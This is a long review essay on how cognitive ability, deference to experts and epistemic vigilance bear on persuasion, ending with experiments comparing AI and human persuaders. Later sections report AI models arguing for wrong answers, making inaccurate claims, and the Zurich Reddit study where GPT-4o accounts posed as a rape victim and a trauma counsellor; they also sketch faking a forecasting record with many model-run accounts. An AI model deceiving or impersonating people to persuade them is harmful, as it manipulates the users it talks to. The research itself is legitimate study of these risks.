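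Other people saw the same numbers presented as data on crime. The rows showed cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. For some people, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer about whether the cream or the ban had worked.

Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, politics made no difference and numeracy helped a lot. Three-quarters of people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy answered that version correctly, but only 57% of people at that level answered the gun-control version correctly. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got seven answers right on the numeracy test with people who got three. The table shows how much more likely the higher scorers were to read the gun data correctly.

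| | Correct answer suits their side | Correct answer goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |

Numeracy therefore helped mainly when the correct answer was welcome. The researchers think people stopped at the shortcut if it gave an answer they liked, and did the harder calculation only if it didn't. Among less numerate people, those who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who wouldn't. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 percentage points.

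In every version of this experiment, the more numerate people did at least as well as the less numerate. They were further apart politically because they found more of the correct answers that suited their politics, not because they made more mistakes in that direction. These results do not support the claim, often made by people citing the experiment, that intelligence makes partisans more wrong.

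Kahan and colleagues argue that this selective effort can be rational for an individual. One person's view of gun control has practically no effect on the law, but that person could lose friends by holding the wrong view. Prior belief could also explain the effort. Someone who already has reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime has grounds for double-checking a table that seems to show the opposite, just as a chemist would recheck a surprising measurement. The experiment can't separate the effects of loyalty and prior belief, because people on each side tend to have both.

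The key estimate, a 20-point increase in the gap, was also imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. Only about 110 people were in the top tenth for numeracy, and about half of them were given the gun problem. Splitting that half by party and by version of the table leaves roughly 14 people in each group, though the model used everyone's answers.

Sultan and colleagues report that later studies with large, representative samples failed to replicate the effect. Their own analysis of headlines did find a small effect of this kind. People were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their side, by about 0.37 for those one standard deviation above the average for analytic thinking and 0.21 for those one standard deviation below. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is so modest, and note that researchers have measured ability with anything from numeracy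 to education. The extra partisanship of more analytic people affected which headlines they were willing to believe, but did not significantly reduce their advantage in telling true headlines from false ones.

This suggests that Pennycook and Rand were right about discernment, and that Kahan's team may have been right about bias, though to a much smaller extent than their experiment implied.

### Favouring one's own side

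In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to look for evidence, judge it and test ideas in ways that favour what one already thinks. They found very little relation between the size of this bias and intelligence.

In one kind of study, people criticised experiments whose results either agreed or disagreed with their opinions. They were harsher when they disagreed with the results, and people with better verbal ability were no less biased. In another, Toplak and Stanovich asked people for arguments on controversial questions, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, and again found a substantial bias in favour of people's own opinions.

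Most of this evidence seems to come from students. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes bias towards one's own side as "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples. Students differ less in ability than the public does, which shrinks correlations. If their scores were only two-thirds as spread out, a true correlation of 0.20 would look like 0.13, so this effect could hide a weak relation but not a strong one. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) notes that scores on tests of rationality rise with fluid intelligence, so bias towards one's own side looks like an exception.

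The bias also affects which sources people trust. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes research in which conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and the reverse held for liberal sources. Each group found its own side's sources more credible. Sounding like an ally may therefore help a persuader about as much with people of high cognitive ability as with anyone else.

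### Headlines don't argue back

Ability protects people best against claims whose flaws they can find by thinking. Someone can find the mistake in the drill-and-hammer problem by adding up two prices, and can notice that a sentence about infinite phenomena has no meaning. Many of the false headlines were implausible to anyone who stopped to think about them. But checking one's first thought helps only if the check can reveal an error, and detecting an invented statistic usually takes knowledge of the subject or a search for the source.

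In McGuire's terms, a headline is an easy message, so readers differ mostly in how readily they yield to it. Able people might lose part of their advantage with headlines when the argument is long or technical.

A reflective reader who doubts a headline can move on. In a conversation, if the same reader says that the figures look wrong, the persuader can explain them, offer others, or concede the point and try another argument. Raising objections may even help the persuader by revealing which doubts to answer, but it may also get the reader better information if the persuader is honest.

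Most persuasion experiments also differ from the headline studies in what they measure. The headline studies mixed true and false claims, so they could separate discernment from bias. A typical persuader argues for one conclusion throughout, so if analytic people change their views less, either discernment or bias could be the reason. To tell which, researchers would have to test the same kind of persuader arguing for both true and false conclusions.

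## Whether deferring to apparent experts is a weakness

Few people know enough to check an invented statistic, so most have to take somebody's word for it or ignore it. According to the first link in the chain, relying on other people's authority is a weakness of less able people. Several philosophers think it is often the most rational thing anyone can do. If they are right, less able people may just have more reason to defer to others.

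### The case for deference

Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* by saying that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and relativity is correct, but has never had the evidence for either. Because he struggled with first-year calculus, he suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he studied.

Suppose a physicist has good evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reason to think the physicist has such evidence, for instance because the physicist has spent years investigating the question. Hardwig argues that this makes it rational for the layperson to believe the claim, even if they can't understand the evidence. Otherwise we would have to conclude that a large share of beliefs in any complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more, because each of them can check a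 smaller share of what is known.

Hardwig then argues, more controversially, that laypeople who overrule an expert replace a better-informed judgement with a worse one, so it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether the objections are any good. Scientists are in the same position outside their own specialism, and even within it. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

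Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson can reasonably reject the word of an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgement where possible. He also grants that false experts will sometimes fool careful people.

Another philosopher, Grundmann, writes that some people judge more reliably because they draw better conclusions from the same evidence. On that view, the case for deferring gets stronger as ability falls. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), which quotes him on this, objects to ranking people this way. It cites the AIDS activists of ACT-UP, outsiders who successfully challenged credentialed experts on technical questions, but concedes that such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and hard work.

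Others doubt that experts deserve so much trust. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This is a good reason not to defer to pundits about next year's economy, but a weaker one when the expert has seen test results that the novice hasn't. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, worries instead that deference closes off debate, but he doesn't think expecting everyone to master complex fields is a satisfactory answer.

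### Choosing between experts

Deferring helps little if two apparent experts disagree, or if one of them is a fraud. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

Novices can't check most of the statements in a technical argument, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman thought quick, smooth delivery was a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

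Goldman argues that agreement from other experts adds nothing if they are only copying one another, as when devoted followers repeat a guru's views. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing.

Bias is easier for a novice to look into. For example, a novice doesn't need to understand cancer to use an analysis Goldman cites of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

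Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. In 2000, ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people who can't follow the calculations can still tell that the astronomer knows something. Luck is an unlikely explanation when an expert finds the right answer among thousands, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others. But novices can seldom find an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the trial to look into an expert witness's past.

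### Counterfeit experts

*Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) is about beliefs that conflict with what the relevant experts think, even though anyone could find out what that is. Climate change denial is one of its main examples. Levy thinks the people who hold such beliefs are mostly reasoning well from misleading evidence, whereas psychologists often blame biases and mental shortcuts.

Levy starts from the point that nearly everyone's beliefs about such subjects depend on whom they trust. People decide whom to trust by signs such as apparent expertise, the number of people who agree and whether a speaker shares their values. Like Kruglanski and Thompson, he regards these signs as genuine evidence. If somebody has tampered with the signs, a person can respond to them correctly and still form a false belief. He compares this to getting lost in a foreign city because pranksters altered the tourist office's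 map.

Some groups go to great lengths to imitate expert sources. Climate change deniers set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the official intergovernmental panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Such imitations mislead the people who believe them and make others trust real journals and institutions less.

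Levy argues that in these conditions none of the usual tests is reliable enough for ordinary people.

| Test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Arguments | A practised debater can seem to have an answer to everything, or raise more points than anyone has time to rebut |
| Agreement | Experts would also seem to agree if universities and journals shut out dissenters |
| Credentials | Some journals publish poor research for a fee, and some small pressure groups have official-sounding names |
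| Bias | Each side can point to the other side's money |
| Track record | It often takes a specialist to say what someone predicted and whether it came true |

Levy tells his readers that they are probably more intelligent than average and more likely than most people to get things right. But he gives much of the credit to their upbringing and education, which taught them which sources to trust. He thinks able people do well largely because they defer well. He also wrote in an earlier article, *Due deference to denialism* (Levy, 2019), that people who reject expert views often seem no less rational than those who accept them.

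The headline studies suggest that Levy underrates individual reasoning, since more reflective people did better in them whatever their education. However, many of the false headlines were obviously implausible, which is rarely true of a technical claim about vaccines or the climate. Levy's account also works less well for people who chose a source because they liked its conclusions, since they were not simply misled about which sources to trust.

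### How gullible people are

Relying on others is less dangerous if people are good at spotting those who would mislead them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that everyone has mental mechanisms for this. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening. Since people communicate constantly, they must judge whom to trust well enough to benefit from communicating on average.

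In their account, people check the source of what they hear, by asking whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and the content, by noticing conflicts with what they already believe. For example, if you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil, because medical training takes years. Noticing the conflict takes little effort, since you were already thinking about Gil to understand the remark.

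Much of their evidence comes from young children. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will give false information. In experiments modelled on Asch's, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw over the judgment of a group that was consistently wrong. If children this young can do these things, the basic forms of vigilance probably don't require high intelligence.

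The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had found apparent evidence of the opposite, that people believe first and doubt afterwards. In one experiment, participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during a "false" signal tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences that matter more if they are false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

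Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later argued against the idea that people are gullible in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. Writing in UnHerd, Harkness (2020) recounts a surprising finding from the book, by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, that the most trusting participants in his experiments were also the best at working out whom to trust. According to Harkness, Mercier also uses historical cases, such as the failure of Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches to win over most people.

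These arguments show that people don't trust blindly, but they can still make many mistakes. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with training or when the liar is three years old. They also think vigilance works much better face to face than on ideas and reputations that spread through a whole population. *Book Review*, an essay on Mercier's book, accepts that people can respond to minor cues without being gullible, but points out that manipulators can still exploit this. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group of believers who don't welcome dissenters, and suggests that people in such circumstances seem to abandon their usual vigilance altogether.

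Vigilance also works partly by keeping speakers honest, because people who mislead their neighbours may lose their reputation. Someone who misleads people through an anonymous account doesn't run that risk and can replace the account in minutes.

### Ignoring clever arguments

A vigilant listener can still lose an argument to someone who is wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes this experience. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which did too. He finally stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots. Some were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of them had to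 be wrong.

Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history at all. He now accepts what archaeology professors think and refuses to change his mind, however good an argument against them sounds. He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and defends it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}$$

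Here the evidence is that an argument sounds convincing. If arguments for false claims sound convincing as often as arguments for true ones, the last fraction is 1 and the person's belief should not change.

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests that almost any smooth talker could out-argue people with little education on most subjects, so they do well to reject whatever sounds "weird". Very clever people may be at greater risk, because those who have rarely met an argument they couldn't judge have had no reason to learn this caution. Alexander offers this as one possible reason a study found that terrorists were disproportionately college-educated, and many of them engineers.

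The part about clever people is speculation, and Alexander himself mentions another explanation for the engineers, that their training encourages black-and-white thinking. But if less able people have learned from past defeats to ignore clever arguments, they could be harder to persuade by argument than able people, which would reverse the second link. They might still follow a simple cue such as a professor's title, so a study would need to test arguments and cues separately.

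Ignoring arguments also protects false beliefs as well as true ones. For example, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird to someone who grew up among believers in it. In the headline studies' terms, the policy changes a person's bias without improving their discernment. Alexander himself applies it mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never adopt it, since they are the ones who can discover that a basic assumption is wrong.

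### When sounding like an expert stops being a good sign

Bayes' rule also shows what happens to a cue when it becomes cheap to fake. Suppose half of all claims on some subject are true, and that expert-sounding prose accompanies 80% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones. A reader who sees such prose should be 80% sure that the claim is true:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

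Now suppose that cheap AI writing raises those figures to 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

In this invented example, a reader who keeps using the old rule is still 80% sure, which is 29 points too sure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that sound expert | 50% | 92.5% |
| Chance that an expert-sounding claim is true | 80% | 51% |
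| Chance that any other claim is true | 20% | 33% |

Clumsy prose is still a warning sign in this example, since only a third of the clumsily written claims are true. But it is no longer much use, because so few claims are written that way.

A reader can notice the change by checking some claims. Under the old conditions, about eight out of ten expert-sounding claims would be true. If only five were true, that would be a strong hint that something had changed, because a result that bad would otherwise occur only about 3% of the time. But the reader has to find out whether each of the ten was true, which might take less than an hour for advice about a leaking tap but may never be possible for claims about the effects of a tariff. Whether more able people learn faster from such feedback about AI is a separate question.

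Readers can also notice that sounding expert has become a weaker sign of truth without checking any claims. Suppose a reader knows that only half the claims on a subject are true, and sees that 92.5% of them now sound expert. Even if every true claim sounds expert, at most about 54% of the expert-sounding ones can be true (50 ÷ 92.5). Anyone can see that the claims have become more polished, but drawing this conclusion takes some reasoning about proportions, which might give more able readers an advantage.

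On the other hand, able readers may have more to lose when language models imitate scholarly style. It takes education to recognise the marks of careful scholarship, such as correct technical terms and caveats in the right places. These marks used to be a fairly good guide for readers who could recognise them, so only those readers lose something when a language model learns to imitate them.

### Signs that are harder to fake

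Readers could rely less on style and more on signs outside the text. A track record depends on events the writer doesn't control. If the text names a source or institution, readers can look up the original report or ask a hospital whether a doctor works there. These signs should therefore be more reliable than style, though all of them have weaknesses.

Someone can fake a track record by hiding the failures. Suppose an operator uses a language model to run 1,024 accounts and has each publish a different sequence of answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions about the future. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so one account is certain to get all ten right. The operator then deletes the others, and new readers see an apparently brilliant forecaster. However, the trick works only when there are few possible answers. With a thousand possible answers to each question, guaranteeing a perfect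 record would take 10³⁰ accounts, so the trick doesn't undermine Goldman's example of the doctor who picks the right medicine.

Levy's examples show that people were imitating institutions long before language models could write well. A model makes it easier to produce the reports and the website, but it can't supply decades of history or recognition from other institutions. A named source protects only the readers who look it up. Other readers take the name as part of the style, so an invented one persuades them equally well.

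A track record is also mainly evidence of competence, and Sperber and colleagues think a reliable informant needs good intentions as well. Even if a language model has an excellent record, readers need to know who is running it and what they want, just as Goldman's novice needs to know who paid for the cancer study. Readers usually can't find this out when they are talking to an anonymous account.

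## AI against human persuaders, in experiments and outside them

The third and fourth links in the chain both compare AI with human persuaders, so testing them requires experiments in which people and models argue for the same conclusions. Over about five years, the typical result of these experiments has gone from a tie to a clear lead for AI, even though researchers have recruited much stronger human opponents. There is much less evidence on whether AI also persuades better outside experiments.

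### Ties with ordinary writers

The first comparisons mostly used single written messages. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an early one in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote about politics. Readers found its messages more factual and logical than messages by people, less angry and less dependent on storytelling, but this gave the model little persuasive advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* summarizes this early work as showing that AI-written messages on issues such as smoking and gun control could change attitudes about as much as human-written ones.

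Hackenburg and Ibrahim pointed out that the human messages in the studies that found ties came from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, whose writing can be poor, so matching them was a fairly low bar.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the seven studies they could find up to May 2025 that met their criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 people. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error ran from about 1 point in favour of humans to about 2 points in favour of AI.

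About three-quarters of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some tested single messages by GPT-3, while others tested live conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Some asked readers how effective a message seemed, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation in results by the AI model, the topic and whether people could reply. Their formula accounted for 82% of the variation, but it fitted six numbers to only 12 results. In that formula, GPT-3 models come out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models after adjusting for topic and format, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the formula may be fitting quirks in the data. The average is more trustworthy than this explanation, but it describes models that are now old.

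In one of the seven studies, published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate a political question online with either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more likely than the human debaters to persuade its opponent, but its lead was clear only when the researchers gave it personal details about the opponent, such as age and political views. The human debaters had no financial reason to try hard, so some of GPT-4's lead may have come from a difference in effort.

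### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports an experiment that paid both sides to address the problem of effort. The experiment also used questions with right answers, which made it possible to distinguish changes of mind toward the right answer from changes away from it.

In the experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question and a bonus for accuracy. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took it alone, and the others chatted during it with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner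 could be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

| | Claude | Paid humans | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader towards the right answer | 89% | 85% | – |
| Followed the persuader towards the wrong answer | 46% | 35% | – |
| Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55% | 62% | 70% |

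Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions, with an overall lead of 7.6 percentage points (d = 0.38). This experiment is one of the seven in the meta-analysis, so individual results can differ widely from the average of 0.02.

The lead was bigger for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3 points). This may be partly because people working alone already got 70% right, which left persuaders less room to help than to mislead. Across both halves of the quiz, people who talked to Claude averaged 69% right, and people who talked to a human averaged 70%, the same as people working alone. Claude made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

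DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, did less well in a follow-up experiment. It beat the human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers (35% against 28%) but had no significant lead overall or for right answers. This comparison is also weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank by about 1 point per question during the quiz, from about 13 points to roughly 4. The decline came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People quickly learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them half the time, and a more careful deceiver would presumably lie less often.

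### Debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to find the best human persuaders and give them every reasonable advantage. Most of the team had also worked on the 2025 experiments with 19 models.

Four experiments included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of ten issues, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

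The human persuaders included laypeople picked at random, laypeople who had won through a four-round persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had competed at world championships. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, they practised for hours, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

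| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The figure for elite debaters before coaching depends on the analysis, and rises to 6.0 if we compare them only with the AI conversations in the same experiment. AI clearly outperformed every group in either analysis. It moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group, so the best human persuaders achieved about 70% of its effect. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

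World-class debaters did only a few points better than people picked at random, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no one among 318 human persuaders who did better than the AI. The debaters had only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. But the estimated differences between persuaders in the same group were small, with a standard deviation of around 0.7 points, so it seems unlikely that an exceptional persuader went unnoticed.

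### Slowing the AI down

For the second experiment, the team built a coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have said at important moments. This may have helped a little, but AI kept a lead of 4.1 points.

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words, with 95 seconds between messages, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the team then limited the AI to about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which made it as persuasive as the coached debaters.

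The handicap also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, average information density predicted persuasion very well, and after adjusting for it, AI and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. It is still unclear why the claims worked, since many facts together can inform people, overwhelm them or just look impressive.

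The human persuaders would not have matched AI by choosing a different style. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. AI's lead in those conversations was 6.0 points, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts.

A tie under these conditions explains the AI's lead, but the lead is still real because nobody who uses AI to persuade has a reason to slow it down. The tie also suggests that the lead depends on typing. A debater who sends 54 words every 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. People speak at around 150 words a minute, and an AI can't speak much faster if listeners are to follow it. The lead could therefore be considerably smaller in spoken conversation, though this is a guess that hasn't been tested.

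People were also bad at noticing when a persuader got things wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. If people can't tell which kind they are talking to, how well informed they end up depends on who built the model and what they told it to do.

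### Which people AI had the largest lead with

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any of 14 audience traits changed the size of AI's lead over human persuaders. Testing the fourth link requires this comparison between AI and humans.

AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the team examined, but its size depended on how much people already knew about the issue. The lead was 7.0 points at one level of knowledge and 5.4 at the other, a difference that remained significant after the team corrected for the number of traits tested.

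The lead was probably 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among people who knew more. The paper doesn't label which figure belongs to which level, so this is an inference from the trait it lists just before, where it gives the 25th percentile first and the 75th second.

On that reading, AI has a somewhat larger advantage with less knowledgeable people. Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's lead by just under a quarter, but knowledgeable people were still clearly more persuaded by AI than by humans. The difference may arise because a persuader who uses many facts has more to offer someone who hasn't heard them before, and not because less knowledgeable people are more gullible. Someone who already knows the main arguments about rent control, for example, has probably taken most of them into account.

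Knowledge of an issue is different from cognitive ability, so this result doesn't directly support the fourth link. Suppose issue knowledge correlates at 0.3 with intelligence, and intelligence affects AI's lead only through issue knowledge. The same comparison for intelligence would then give a difference of about half a point (1.6 × 0.3). In the worked example near the beginning, detecting a difference of 3 points between ability groups took about 5,600 people, so detecting half a point would take about 200,000. An effect that small would hardly matter in any one conversation, and an ordinary experiment would be too small to detect it.

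Intelligence could also matter in ways unrelated to knowledge, for instance if more able people are quicker to find the weak point in an unfamiliar argument. The result for knowledge is not evidence for or against this possibility.

### What was left months later

In September 2026 the team contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

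| | Straight afterwards | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the control group. AI's effect was still significant, but the human persuaders' effect wasn't. AI's lead over them had fallen to 1.5 points, a difference that was also significant.

Petty and Cacioppo's model gives a reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders. Long, instant messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people haven't thought through tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of this, since 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. These percentages are very uncertain, because the margin of error for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from about −1 to 2 points. They could have kept a quarter of their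 original effect or none.

A single conversation of about 14 minutes had an effect of 2 points after about ten months. That is small for one person, but many people now talk to chatbots every day. Nobody knows whether the effects of a hundred conversations would add up or whether later conversations would have much less effect than the first.

### Giving away money

The fourth experiment tested what people would do with money, since they can agree with something without giving anything up. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The team told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found this effective.

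Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, neither persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper makes too much of this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about ordinary giving. The firm's real campaigns for Save the Children support this objection, since they raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. People may give away a few pence they received from researchers minutes earlier much more readily than £36 of their own money. The canvassers were also typing,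 which may have made them less persuasive.

Still, the experiment shows that AI's lead extends beyond what people say on a rating scale. Opinions and actions don't always move together, since someone can be convinced that a law is unjust and still not sign a petition against it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work, by several members of the same team, on whether AI can get people to take political action. In that work, AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act.

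### Why the effects are hard to see in the world

Even if AI can beat professional canvassers, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of campaigns or governments using it with obvious results. The technology is available to every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world, and Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion outside them.

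Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, gives a lower estimate. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. The experiments suggest the top of that range or higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have affected the world. This estimate doesn't really contradict Hackenburg's, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly. The definition includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, none of which a 14-minute chat can test.

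Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people, but thinks it may be harder to turn that ability into real influence. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly caution that their results came from long conversations in a paid survey, and that it would be difficult to get many people to sit through such conversations anywhere else. They also note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

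A campaign AI's effect on overall opinion depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. Suppose one voter in 50 has a full conversation with the AI, and it is as persuasive as it was in the experiments. The average opinion of all voters would move by about 0.3 points immediately afterwards (14 ÷ 50), and by about 0.04 points once most of the effect had faded. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could not reliably detect either change.

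The absence of visible effects is therefore weak evidence against the laboratory results. Effects would be equally hard to see if AI persuaded poorly outside experiments or if it persuaded as well as it does in them but hardly anyone had these conversations. Tadepalli's argument is stronger as a claim about AI's total influence so far. Campaigns spend a lot of money on persuasion, so if AI conversations were an easy way to win votes, somebody would probably have shown it by now.

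Tadepalli also mentions a study a little closer to real politics, in which researchers had AI talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They found effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But the conversations were still part of a study, so the same doubt about reach applies.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Linch, the accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of real users. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

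OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4o on the same kind of arguments, but with hired contractors as raters. The model ranked only at about the 78th percentile of human writers in that test. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests may understate what a model can do.

Another explanation for the gap is that the Reddit accounts lied about who they were. In different conversations the model posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *Artificial Influence* had predicted that a lack of first-hand experience would put machines at a disadvantage, but here the model invented some. An honest human user couldn't do that, so the 98th-percentile result reflects both argument and deception. Linch considers this a reason to take the experiment more seriously, because people who use AI to do serious harm will use deception too.

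The experiment is limited as evidence about the public, because users of r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and so are unusually willing to listen. But it is the clearest sign here that AI can also persuade people outside paid surveys, and it makes Tadepalli's unqualified "no" seem too strong.

### Who ends up talking to a persuasive AI

Concealing that the persuader is an AI may not always make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against their view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

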